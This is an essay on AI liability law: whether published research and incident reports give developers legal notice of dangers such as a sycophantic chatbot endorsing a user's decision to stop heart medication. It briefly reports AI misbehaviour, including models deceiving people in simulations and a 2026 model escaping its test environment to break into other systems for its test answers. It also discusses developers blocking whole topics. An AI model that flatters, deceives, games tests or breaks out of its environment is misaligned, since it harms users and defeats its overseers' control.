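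Ramakrishnan also comes close to treating published test results as notice. He cites a 2023 case in which New York's highest court let a claim proceed against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The court emphasised that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan argues that developers should have a similar duty to guard against fraud by their AI agents. He considers the risk "readily foreseeable" because researchers have already observed leading models deceiving people in simulations. The comparison is imperfect because the bank's warning signs came from its own employee, while a research paper may describe another company's model.

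### Whether a broad category makes everything foreseeable

Almost any injury involving an AI agent could count as misuse, misalignment or malfunction. Critics may say that if foreseeing the category of injury is enough, developers have notice of everything and foreseeability no longer limits their liability.

Abungu answers that he would leave the breach and proximate cause stages unchanged. To decide breach, jurors would still consider how likely and how serious the harm would have seemed to a reasonable developer, and what precautions the defendant could have taken. They would have to judge the developer by what it knew or should have known at the time. Even a careless developer could win on proximate cause if the type of injury was unforeseeable, if it happened through an unexpected chain of events, or if the victim was outside the group the developer had put at risk. Abungu would also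 exclude purely financial losses.

The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating make a related criticism of removing foreseeability from the duty stage. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harms will not make people more careful, because nobody can guard against a danger they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that foreseeability still limits liability at the later stages. He adds that developers might respond with general precautions, such as more transparent models.

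His answer deals with the fear of unlimited liability, but it also means that the plaintiff will not win by relying on a broad category. A company that knows only that AI systems sometimes malfunction does not know what to do about it. From the papers on flattery, the chatbot company would have learned to check, before release, whether its model agreed with users who were plainly wrong. A specific report is therefore much stronger evidence of breach than a general warning about AI.

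The same is true of failure-to-warn claims. In the Taser case, the Ninth Circuit required evidence of the particular danger, not just of a broad category of harm.

Jurors also need a standard for how much a careful developer reads. Ramakrishnan notes that Bryan Choi's 2024 article "AI Malpractice" suggests a professional standard of care like the one for doctors. The jury would then judge the conduct of the people who built the system, without deciding whether the software behaved reasonably. This would help the case for notice, since patients expect their doctors to keep up with medical research. But courts often measure doctors against what other doctors do. If few developers check incident databases, a professional standard could protect those who do not.

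### The argument from deliberate ignorance

In the 1990s there was no toxicity research on more than 80% of the chemicals on the market. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) blamed this partly on the courts. People who developed cancer or another disease years after exposure to a chemical had to produce research showing that the chemical could cause it. The manufacturer was in the best position to do that research, but any hazard it found would give the victims' lawyers their evidence. Without the research, it could usually avoid liability, because victims and government programmes were unlikely to do the work themselves. Even exemplary testing did not reliably protect a manufacturer from lawsuits.

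Wagner distinguishes questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. She cites a calculation that it would take six million rodents to show, with 95% confidence, that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. No one runs experiments that large, but many basic safety tests are affordable. A chatbot company cannot test every possible conversation, but it can check what its model tells people who want to stop taking prescribed medicine.

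She was criticizing the rule on proving causation, but her reasoning also applies to notice. Suppose it would cost the chatbot company $20,000 to search the published research and $1 million to fix the flattery problem. Without the fix, the company expects its chatbot to cause injuries worth $5 million in damages. If it is liable only for dangers it actually knows about, it pays nothing as long as it does not search. If it searches and fixes the problem, it pays $1.02 million. Under constructive notice, it would expect to pay the $5 million if it left the problem unfixed, even if it had never searched, so searching and fixing would be cheaper.

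The numbers are invented, but companies do have an incentive to stay ignorant wherever the law requires actual knowledge, as California appears to for failure to recall. Constructive notice removes only part of that incentive, because a company that never reads a paper is still less exposed to punitive damages.

Rane makes a similar argument about AI in *The Foreseeability Paradox*. She points out that models can fail in ways that would not occur to a person. Researchers found, for example, that an image classifier that seemed very good at recognising wolves was actually recognising the snow in the background. Developers have the time and computing power to look for such problems, but Rane argues that they have little incentive to investigate thoroughly or share what they find. She would require developers of closed models, whose code is not public, to investigate their models' behaviour,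 document attempts to correct harmful tendencies and explain the results to outsiders.

This is good support for a duty to test, but weaker support for treating other people's reports as notice. Rane stresses that every AI system is different and that the only way to find out what a model has learned is to study that model. A developer could quote her to explain why it ignored a paper about someone else's model.

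Chatbots also differ from toxic chemicals in important ways. Wagner acknowledged that her argument might not apply to harms that appear immediately, because causation is easier to prove. A chatbot's bad advice can injure someone within days and leave a written record. Outside researchers also publish a great deal about AI failures, so a developer cannot keep the public ignorant simply by doing no research. But Ramakrishnan notes that the leading independent testers need developers' cooperation to get access to their systems, and that many of the testers' staff used to work for those developers.

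Counting public reports as notice could also encourage companies to attack them. Wagner (2004) argues that, when the stakes are high, companies will spend money to discredit public research that suggests their activities are harmful. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024) describes how corporations have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research that plaintiffs need. An AI developer that expects a paper to become evidence against it has a reason to dispute the paper's methods, even if those methods are sound.

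Constructive notice of public reports does not address dangers that only a company's own tests would reveal. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could require extra damages when a developer injures someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident.

### Rules that would make notice less important

Some proposals would help injured people without a court having to decide what the developer should have read. Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine for negligence cases. A plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without any other evidence that the developer was careless. His examples include a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide and one that endorses a psychotic user's delusions. He offers two possible tests for a malfunction: whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort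 if a person did it, and whether it violates a clear expectation of safety. In a stronger version of the doctrine, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

Plaintiffs would save the cost of finding expert witnesses, who may be reluctant to testify against companies they rely on for access or funding. Ramakrishnan concedes that lawyers would then have less reason to uncover how the company made its decisions. But he thinks it would be unfair to make an injured person bear that cost for the public's benefit, and he expects lawyers to keep investigating anyway, because evidence of bad conduct can increase damages.

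The doctrine would work best for shocking failures, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide. If a chatbot casually agreed that a man no longer needed his medication, the failure would be less obvious. The developer could still persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care, and the plaintiff might need the published papers to rebut that argument.

Weil goes further and supports strict liability, because he thinks some failures come from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, so a court could not identify a reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a dangerous model can itself be negligent. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug with actual or constructive knowledge that the drug is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, an AI company's liability would still depend partly on what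 it should have known.

Ramakrishnan also worries about disasters too large for a developer to pay for. He imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage, and the other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of causing five trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the company might persuade a jury that it had been careful by choosing the safer release. This problem is serious for catastrophic risks but hardly matters for damages as small as one man's hospital bills.

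Legislatures could also change the rules. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published a model bill for states, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It would classify the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Developers would be responsible for harmful outputs "without regard to whether the specific output was foreseen by any person". They could not argue in their defense that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Ramakrishnan notes that California already bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense.

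The bill would also weaken the state-of-the-art defence. A court could find a model defective if it fell short of the bill's standards for human control, safety and testing, even if its developer had followed the state of the art. Developers would have to keep test results and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. These records would make it easier to prove actual knowledge. However, the bill would have a narrower reach, since it excludes systems built and used for a single, well-defined task.

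Under the bill, notice would remain essential for one kind of claim, failure to warn, in which the plaintiff must still show that the company "knew or should have known" of the risk. The safety measures that a court must consider include channels for receiving reports of harm, but not searches for reports published elsewhere. If the man sued the chatbot company for failing to warn him, the court would still have to decide whether the company should have found the papers on flattery.

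## The case that public reports should not count as notice

Opponents of constructive notice argue that public reports are too unreliable and too numerous for courts to assume that developers know what is in them. They also argue that jurors will judge old reports with hindsight and without the necessary expertise. Free-speech advocates object that broad liability would make chatbots refuse to discuss useful subjects. Most of these writers were discussing AI liability or incident reporting in general, so their arguments need some adapting to the question of notice.

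### Reports that do not explain the failure

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, has proposed a national AI incident database. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, while reporting near misses would be voluntary. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome and might "just ultimately not produce information that's all that useful". He would limit reporting to critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. He added that such reporting could expose companies to lawsuits.

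Thierer was criticising reports that companies would have to write about their own systems. His complaint about usefulness applies even more to the existing databases, which rely mostly on news stories and seldom include a system's activity logs. Suppose a database entry describes a chatbot that told a woman to stop taking her blood thinners, and the only source is an interview with her son. The developer of another chatbot cannot tell whether the model was flattering her, had outdated information about the drug or misread her question, and each of those faults needs a different fix. The son may also have misunderstood what happened.

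But a report can give notice even if it is unproven or doesn't explain the cause. The customer who mentions a dripping refrigerator has not diagnosed the leak, and the jurors in the breast implant case could treat unproven complaints as evidence of what the manufacturer was being told. An AI developer can also investigate more easily than most manufacturers, because it can ask its own model the same question in hundreds of ways. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society told Bloomberg Government that companies could look for a root cause once they saw several similar incidents.

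Jeanmarie also argued that a reporting system would reduce companies' legal risk, because a company that learned from reported incidents and made improvements would have evidence of due diligence. But a plaintiff can use the same reasoning to argue that a company's failure to read the reports is evidence of carelessness.

Thierer's objection is still a good reason not to treat a vague report as giving a developer full knowledge of a danger. At most, the entry about blood thinners should lead a developer to run some tests, and a plaintiff would have to show what those tests would have found. The objection is much weaker against the papers on flattery because they are far more specific.

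### Too many reports to read

The three main databases contain about 9,000 incidents, and developers would also have to consider research papers, system cards and red-team disclosures. If courts assumed that a developer had read all of this, almost any plaintiff could find a report that resembled their injury, and the requirement to prove that the developer "knew or should have known" of the danger would exclude hardly any plaintiffs.

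The California Supreme Court's worry about turning manufacturers into insurers would apply here too. Many scholars favour strict liability for companies that distribute AI commercially and expect liability insurance to compensate the victims. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that they overlook how much expanding liability would add to the cost of compensating people this way.

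Dean Ball, a policy writer, thinks this has happened before. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he blames the growth of American product liability for a crisis in the insurance industry. Medical malpractice premiums rose by 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, some cities could not get insurance, and towns removed diving boards from their pools. Ball accepts that the evidence on how many lives strict liability saved is mixed, but he considers the expansion of liability a failure overall.

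He mainly criticizes strict liability and describes negligence as much more lenient. An insurer pays whether or not anyone was careless, but imputing knowledge of a paper to a developer does not prove that the developer was careless or that its carelessness caused the injury.

New Jersey's test for constructive knowledge also covers only information that was reasonably available, and courts have never defined such knowledge as everything in print. A developer could satisfy a similar rule by following the most reliable sources on the methods it uses, provided the search was worth the effort. The chatbot company could have found the papers on flattery without reading 9,000 incident entries.

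The volume of reports therefore makes it unreasonable to require developers to read everything, but not to require them to read selectively. It is hard to decide which sources a careful developer would select. Drug companies have established medical journals and a regulator that collects reports of side effects, but AI developers have no agreed reading list. Until courts or a standards body set one, a developer may learn which papers it should have read only when someone sues.

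### The effect of hindsight

Hindsight bias leads people who know that an accident happened to overestimate how likely it was beforehand. It matters in negligence cases because jurors must judge a precaution by what the defendant could have known at the time. Judge Learned Hand's well-known formula for negligence compares the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of injury, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. A defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution when

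*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a developer could guard against a failure described in a paper for $50,000. An injury would cost $1 million, but only one in 100 such papers describes a failure that later injures someone. The expected loss is $10,000, so the developer may reasonably do nothing. Jurors would know about the injury and would see the paper that proved right without the other 99, so they might put the chance at one in ten. The expected loss would then be $100,000, and the same decision would look negligent.

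Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people make this mistake in a negligence case. They played recordings to 76 Stanford undergraduates. One group heard a planning committee discuss whether the city of Duluth should hire a winter drawbridge operator, who could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. The other participants heard a trial held after the city had decided against hiring an operator, a barge had become stuck under the bridge, and the resulting flood had damaged a bakery.

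The witnesses gave nearly identical testimony in both versions. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring the operator was worthwhile only if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. Of the 25 people at the planning meeting, six (24%) wanted to hire the operator. Of the 51 who heard the trial, 29 (56.9%) held the city responsible for not hiring one.

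About half of the trial group also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. Of these, 56.0% held the city liable, almost the same as the 57.7% among those who heard no warning. A standard instruction to jurors may therefore do little to protect an AI developer from hindsight.

The evidence in both versions included a memorandum from the city's Disaster Preparedness Commission that listed flooding among several hazards of the new bridge and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. The commission's chairman disputed the risk. About three-quarters of the people who saw this warning before any flood thought it did not justify the expense of an operator, while most of those who saw it after a flood thought the city should have acted on it. Hindsight could likewise make a disputed AI paper seem a stronger warning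 to a jury than it would have seemed before the harm. It could also distort jurors' judgment of whether a reasonable developer would have found the paper.

Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged that their participants were students who decided alone, without the discussion a jury would have. They also gave no instructions on the burden of proof, which may have exaggerated the effect. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's original 1975 study of hindsight. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the other two failed.

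Recent evidence on negligence in particular is stronger. Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In one, participants read about a strawberry farmer who spent her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. Those who read that a flood had killed three people thought that a flood had been more likely, and that she should have been more aware of the risk, than those who read that nothing had happened.

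Trying the case before a judge would not remove hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 study by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan that found this bias in judges' assessments of negligence. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for legal practitioners, predicts that more AI cases will survive early motions and that more design choices will be "scrutinised through hindsight".

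The most promising remedy is expert evidence. Kneer and Skoczeń found that asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome, or to consider other outcomes, helped somewhat. Having an expert state how probable the harm had been beforehand worked best. In an AI case, an expert could tell jurors how many similar reports existed when the developer made its decision and how many had led to injuries.

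Experts on AI often cannot supply a reliable probability, because test results seldom show how often a failure would injure a user. Hindsight bias therefore remains the most serious objection to constructive notice. It justifies asking the plaintiff for evidence that the report stood out before the injury, for example that other researchers had reproduced the result or that competing developers had changed their products because of it. But it is not a reason to ignore public reports altogether, because it affects every negligence case, including those in which the company had read the warning.

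### Juries and a changing field

A lawsuit over a chatbot released in 2026 may not reach a jury until the 2030s. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, argues that this makes litigation a poor way to set standards for AI. Courts decide what reasonable care required only after someone has been injured, and the judges and jurors who decide are not experts. Fathom thinks this matters less for something like a speed limit than for AI, where a juror has the hard task of deciding whether a company chose the right tests and safeguards ten years earlier, when the field was new and disorganised. By then, other companies are unlikely to learn from the verdict what they should do.

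Ball, a fellow at Fathom, has similar doubts about jurors. In Hyperdimensional, he cites Dewayne Johnson, a California school groundskeeper who developed cancer after a broken hose covered him in the weedkiller Roundup. A jury awarded Johnson $289 million, which fell to $21 million after appeals, even though the Environmental Protection Agency considered the product's main ingredient unlikely to cause cancer. Ball asks why jurors so often find dangers that expert regulators did not. Replying to a reader on Hyperdimensional, he said judges and juries were "not very" well suited to technical decisions.

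The Roundup case is less one-sided than Ball suggests. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified Roundup's active ingredient as probably carcinogenic, so the jury had to choose between experts who disagreed. The reader who pressed Ball had pointed out that regulators make mistakes and that courts ought to be able to correct them. The reader also argued that courts lack the expertise to tell whether an AI company's safety measures are meaningful, so companies will always be able to claim that they took reasonable care. If so, courts' lack of expertise might make them too lenient.

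Research on mock jurors also suggests that they are not simply hostile to AI companies. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. At first, participants could blame the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person using it or the AI system itself, and 36% put some of the blame on the system. They were then told that an AI system cannot be legally at fault, and they divided the blame again. When participants had blamed the system, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user 27% to 73% of the time, depending on the method of calculation. The participants answered an online survey and did not deliberate, but the results give a developer some reason to expect that jurors will spread the blame.

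Some legal scholars defend the courts as flexible enough to handle AI. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that judges and juries adapted tort law to the internet without replacing it, and sees no evidence that they cannot do the same for AI. Ramakrishnan makes a similar case for negligence, whose general duty of care can cover harms from models that a company uses only internally or fails to protect from theft. But he thinks lawsuits alone are inadequate and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' safety work in advance.

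Judges can also keep weak evidence from jurors, as the Ninth Circuit did when it rejected the studies in the Taser case. Jurors hear from experts, and they have long decided equally technical questions about asbestos and medical implants. Fathom is probably right that verdicts will come too late to guide developers, but verdicts can still compensate the injured, as the one for Clarence Borel's widow did decades after the first research on asbestos.

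### Standards and contracts in place of notice

Fathom would prefer that experts set standards of care and update them constantly, and that companies have clear and affordable ways to comply. It promotes independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI systems against such standards. It also wants plaintiffs to remain able to have their claims heard in court, and admits that the two aims are hard to balance.

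Ball offers three alternatives in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*:

- A central regulator, perhaps like the Food and Drug Administration, would oversee developers. In return, they would receive complete protection from liability or firm limits on it.
- The industry or a standards body would establish best practices. Companies that followed them would have a safe harbour from lawsuits, and companies that did not could still sell their products at their own risk.
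- AI systems would negotiate contracts that divided the risks of each commercial use of an AI agent. Developers would be shielded from tort claims, but would have to publish basic information about their models' training, reliability and security.

The first two would move much of the work of reading public reports from individual developers to a regulator or standards body. Its staff could decide which findings mattered and change the rules to reflect them. This would answer the objections about volume and expertise, but how well people were protected would depend on the rules. If the body overlooked the papers on flattery, a company that had followed its standards might owe the injured man nothing.

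Ball recognises that political interests can distort a regulator's work and that courts tend to erode limits on liability over time. Legislation would also be necessary, since voluntary compliance may not protect anyone from lawsuits. A Hyperdimensional reader from the car industry complained that American manufacturers meet international safety standards and still get sued at home.

The contract proposal works best for businesses that can bargain over terms. Another reader objected that it does not address bystanders who never agreed to a contract. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for third parties, but bystanders would have no say in the amount. He thinks that tort law "in all likelihood" already applies to AI, so he does not argue that developers can relax in the meantime.

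### The risk to useful speech

In 1988 two people became so ill from eating wild mushrooms that they needed liver transplants. They had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, which identified the mushrooms as safe, and they sued the publisher. The Ninth Circuit held in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy.

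Tone (2026) argues in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* that courts should usually treat information from chatbots the same way. Tone works for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. Unlike a newspaper, which can review every sentence before publication, a developer cannot review every answer its model gives. If developers faced broad liability for bad advice, they would use blunt tools and might block whole subjects, starting with practical ones such as dental problems, cleaning chemicals and leaking roofs.

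This argument would make public reports largely irrelevant to such claims. Tone accepts that repeated warnings about a model could help prove that harm was foreseeable and that the developer was careless. But a plaintiff must first establish that the developer owed a duty of care, and Tone argues that warnings cannot create one where the First Amendment weighs against imposing one.

The comparison with books is imperfect. The mushroom publisher failed to check what other people had written, while the chatbot company chose the training method that made its model flatter users. Tone acknowledges that chatbots also hold long conversations and give guidance well beyond the static information in a book. Courts have not always accepted the speech argument either. In a case Fathom describes, a judge allowed a negligence claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed.

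The risk that developers will block whole subjects also depends on what they have notice of. A general warning that chatbots give dangerous medical advice might persuade a company to stop its model from discussing medicine at all, which would harm people who benefit from accurate answers. The papers on flattery point to a narrower solution, because a company can train its model to disagree with mistaken users and still let it discuss heart medication. Courts could limit the damage to speech by asking only whether the developer should have taken a specific precaution that still let the model discuss the subject.

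The speech objection is much weaker when an AI system acts. Tone cites an OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment in 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems to find the answers to its test. The First Amendment may offer little protection from liability for that kind of conduct, so a public report of one agent's break-in could still be used against the developer of another.

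## The case for graded notice with protection for those who report

A person can accept the objections about volume and hindsight and still think a developer should respond when it reads that another company's chatbot told a woman to stop taking her blood thinners. Supporters of graded notice would make the required response depend on the quality of the report. A weak report would oblige the developer to investigate. If an independent team had reproduced a finding, or a public authority had made it, the law would treat the developer as knowing about the danger. The law would also protect companies that report their own failures candidly, because the public record will stay thin if they keep quiet.

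This position combines ideas from different sources. Its duty to investigate comes from the general rules on inquiry notice and constructive knowledge, not from anyone writing about AI.

Others have argued for protecting those who report AI failures. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024) proposes a voluntary national hub for sharing information about these failures with the federal government. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, wants a "blameless safety culture" like aviation's. Representative Nathaniel Moran has introduced a bill that would keep companies' reports out of court. Neither McGregor nor Moran says what one company's report should require other companies to do, so the ladder below combines their ideas with the court rulings.

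### From a news story to a reproduced test

| Report | What the developer would have to do | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|
| One news story or database entry without technical detail | Put similar questions to its own model and keep the results | Notice of whatever that check would have revealed |
| Several similar incidents, or repeated complaints from users | Look for a common cause and consider a temporary warning | Notice of the pattern, and of what a proper investigation would have found |
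| One paper with experimental results on a method the developer uses | Repeat the experiment on its own model | Notice of what the experiment would have shown |
| A result that an independent team has reproduced, or an official finding | Fix the fault, warn users, or show that its own model does not have it | Knowledge of the danger, even if nobody at the company read the finding |

The lower rungs require little because checking a model is usually much cheaper than changing it. In the earlier example, a $50,000 precaution would prevent a $1 million injury, but only one paper in 100 describes a failure that later hurts someone. Taking the precaution for all 100 papers would cost a developer $5 million, while ignoring them all would lead to a single $1 million injury. If a $1,000 test could reliably show whether the developer's own model has the fault, testing for all 100 failures and fixing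 the one that matters would cost $150,000. Doing nothing looks reasonable when the only alternative is the full precaution, but it is hard to defend once a cheap test exists.

Graded notice also reduces the effect of hindsight, because a later injury cannot change whether another team had reproduced a paper's result by the date of sale. A judge could settle that question from publication dates before jurors considered how much the paper should have worried anyone.

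Reproduction is an imperfect measure of evidence because researchers may never repeat an important experiment, and a company can make repetition harder by restricting access to its models. Grading notice only by the strength of the evidence would also treat a report of rude answers the same as an equally well-supported report that a model encouraged suicide. Courts would have to require companies to do more, sooner, when the possible injury is severe, which would make the requirements at each level less predictable.

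The highest grade of notice should also allow a defence for a developer that ran a sound test and found no fault, as California's negligence law might already do.

In the case of the man who stopped his heart medication, the papers on flattery would reach at least the third rung, because they reported results on the training method that the chatbot company used. They would reach the top rung if independent teams had found the same effect. Either way, the company would have had to test its own chatbot for flattery, assuming it had found the papers or should have. How hard a developer must look is a separate question, although the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models already includes a commitment to monitor outside sources.

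Each test that the ladder requires creates a record that an injured person's lawyers may later obtain. If a test finds the fault in the chatbot, the company also has actual knowledge of it. The duty to investigate depends on companies being candid, but these risks could lead them to test less or write less down.

### Whether fear of lawsuits keeps companies quiet

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, thinks this fear explains why companies have not shared their incidents. He had hoped that companies and governments would contribute to a common pool of data, but after eight years they mostly have not. Companies have the engineers and operational details needed to explain a failure. But a record of harm is useful to anyone suing over it, and the company may have to hand it over in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side obtains documents from the other.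 McGregor therefore thinks the companies that best understand AI failures are the most reluctant to document them.

Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. These records serve some of the same purposes as incident reports but don't explicitly describe harm. The label may make little difference in court, where a plaintiff could use a bug report about a dangerous answer much as Florence Vassallo used the complaints about implants.

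McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their in-house lawyers translate them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. For example, an engineer might receive a requirement that the chatbot not endorse stopping prescribed medication, but not the account of the patient whose case prompted it. McGregor is working with a group called Arcadia Impact on how to organise this.

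His advice could make products safer, especially at companies that would otherwise record nothing. But an engineer who does not know how a failure happened may fix the wrong fault. The advice would also leave injured people with less written evidence, and it would not help other developers, because the incidents would stay inside the company.

McGregor offers a well-informed explanation but no measurements. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) has the best collection of them, drawn from a review of reporting in nine American industries. People and companies in those industries commonly name legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their main reasons for not reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. This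 directly supports McGregor's view, but the physicians were predicting their own behaviour, and a corporation may weigh liability differently from a doctor who fears a malpractice suit.

The best-known example of protected reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots and other workers submit reports, NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and some contained information not available elsewhere.

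This is good evidence that people will use a system they trust, but weaker evidence about lawsuits, because the system mainly protects reporters from punishment by the regulator. Wei and Heim also credit NASA's independence from the regulator and the industry's early involvement in the design, so the total does not show how many reports the legal protection produced.

The Federal Railroad Administration copied the model, again with NASA as administrator, but only 23 of 800 American railroad companies took part. Confidentiality was not enough to persuade the rest to join, and some participants later withdrew because they thought the programme was ineffective. Wei and Heim expect AI developers to be hard to recruit too, because they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details about their models.

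Other evidence supports mandatory reporting. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Attorneys general can sue companies, and that threat may have made companies more careful. Another analysis estimated that 90% of the reports in a central Food and Drug Administration database came from medical device manufacturers that were legally required to file them.

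Mandatory reporting also has problems. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Car manufacturers facing vague requirements gave regulators misleading answers and denied defects. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the problems the regulator had identified. Wei and Heim also warn that companies expecting litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, so a mandatory report may contain little information.

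The claim that liability deters reporting is therefore plausible, and the physicians' answers support it. But none of this evidence shows how much more an AI company would report if the law protected it. Lawmakers should be cautious about depriving injured people of evidence for a benefit of unknown size.

### Learning from failures and holding companies responsible

Wei and Heim describe the design of a reporting system as a set of seven choices:

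- **Goal:** whether the system exists to learn from failures or to hold someone responsible for them.
- **People involved:** who submits reports and who receives them.
- **Type of incident:** whether reports concern safety, legal rights or security.
- **Stage of danger:** whether people report a fault in the system, a situation that exposes it, a near miss or an actual injury.
- **Enforcement:** whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory.
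- **Identity:** whether the reporter is named openly, known only to the recipient or anonymous.
- **Follow-up:** whether the recipient shares the information, publishes it, audits the company or takes regulatory action.

A reporting system's goal affects most of its other design choices. People will submit few reports to a voluntary system meant for learning if the recipient can fine them. Anonymous reports make it difficult to investigate anybody, which is a problem if the goal is accountability. Few systems pursue both goals, and Wei and Heim suggest building a separate system for each.

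Graded notice needs both protected reports, which would help companies learn, and lawsuits, which would hold them responsible. This is difficult because both would rely on the same facts. For example, Wei and Heim report general agreement that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses, because nobody was hurt. But if the same fault later injures someone, the earlier near miss may be the injured person's best evidence of notice.

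### What each protection would cost injured people

Suppose the chatbot company did read about the woman and her blood thinners. In March it tested its chatbot and found that the chatbot often agreed with users who wanted to stop taking medication. The company reported the result to a government agency but left the chatbot unchanged, and in June the man was hospitalized. Whether he could prove what the company knew would depend on how the law protected the report.

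The mildest protection is a statement that a company does not admit wrongdoing by reporting a serious incident. The European Commission's reporting template for powerful general-purpose models includes one, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal. Such a statement would barely weaken the man's case. He could not present the report as an admission of fault, but the statement alone would not stop him from using the report to show what the company knew in March. For the same reason, it may do little to reassure a nervous company.

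A bar on using reports in court would protect the developer more. Moran's bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would prevent anyone from obtaining a report through discovery or using it as evidence in a case against the developer that filed it. The bar would also cover messages and documents created solely to prepare the report. The developer would still be liable if the plaintiff could prove the case with information obtained independently.

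The man could therefore still ask for the test results from March, because the company had created them before it decided to report. He would lose the document that explained the results and showed that senior staff had understood them. Losing it would hurt him most in a claim for punitive damages, which requires proof that the company consciously disregarded the danger. He also might not know what to ask for, since the bill would exempt the report from federal, state and local disclosure laws.

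Courts already make some trades of this kind. In the Taser case, the court excluded the company's later warning under a rule meant to avoid discouraging safety measures. But that warning came after Michael Rosa's death, while the chatbot company's report came before the man's injury and could have prevented it.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers and documents that lawyers prepare for litigation. It generally covers what an engineer tells a lawyer to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Under McGregor's approach, the company might withhold a memo to its lawyers about the March test but would still have to produce the test results. Companies also worry that they will lose the privilege if they give a privileged document to a regulator. Moran's bill would preserve the privilege. This clause would disadvantage the man little more than privilege already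 does, as long as companies did not send routine safety work through their lawyers just to hide it.

Immunity could cost the man the most, depending on what it covered. The aviation system mainly protects people from the regulator, and a similar rule for AI would leave his own claim intact. Moran's bill goes further than protecting individual reporters: it would bar federal, state and local governments from using reported information to regulate a developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting law itself. Agencies could still use the information to respond to public safety risks. Immunity from private claims over the reported failure would leave the man to pay his own hospital bills, but the bill does not provide it.

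The best exchange would be a narrow bar that covers the report but leaves test results, complaints and decisions about fixes open to discovery. Lawmakers could also withdraw the protection from a company that reported a danger and then took no reasonable steps to deal with it. Otherwise, the chatbot company, which did nothing for three months, would get the same protection as a company that fixed the fault in a day.

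### What companies must report

Several governments already require some reports, but they usually protect companies less than Moran proposes. The table compares the main laws with two bills introduced in the US Congress in June 2026.

| Law or bill | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authorities |
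| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, which may share reports with other parts of government |
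| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which may share reports with other government bodies |
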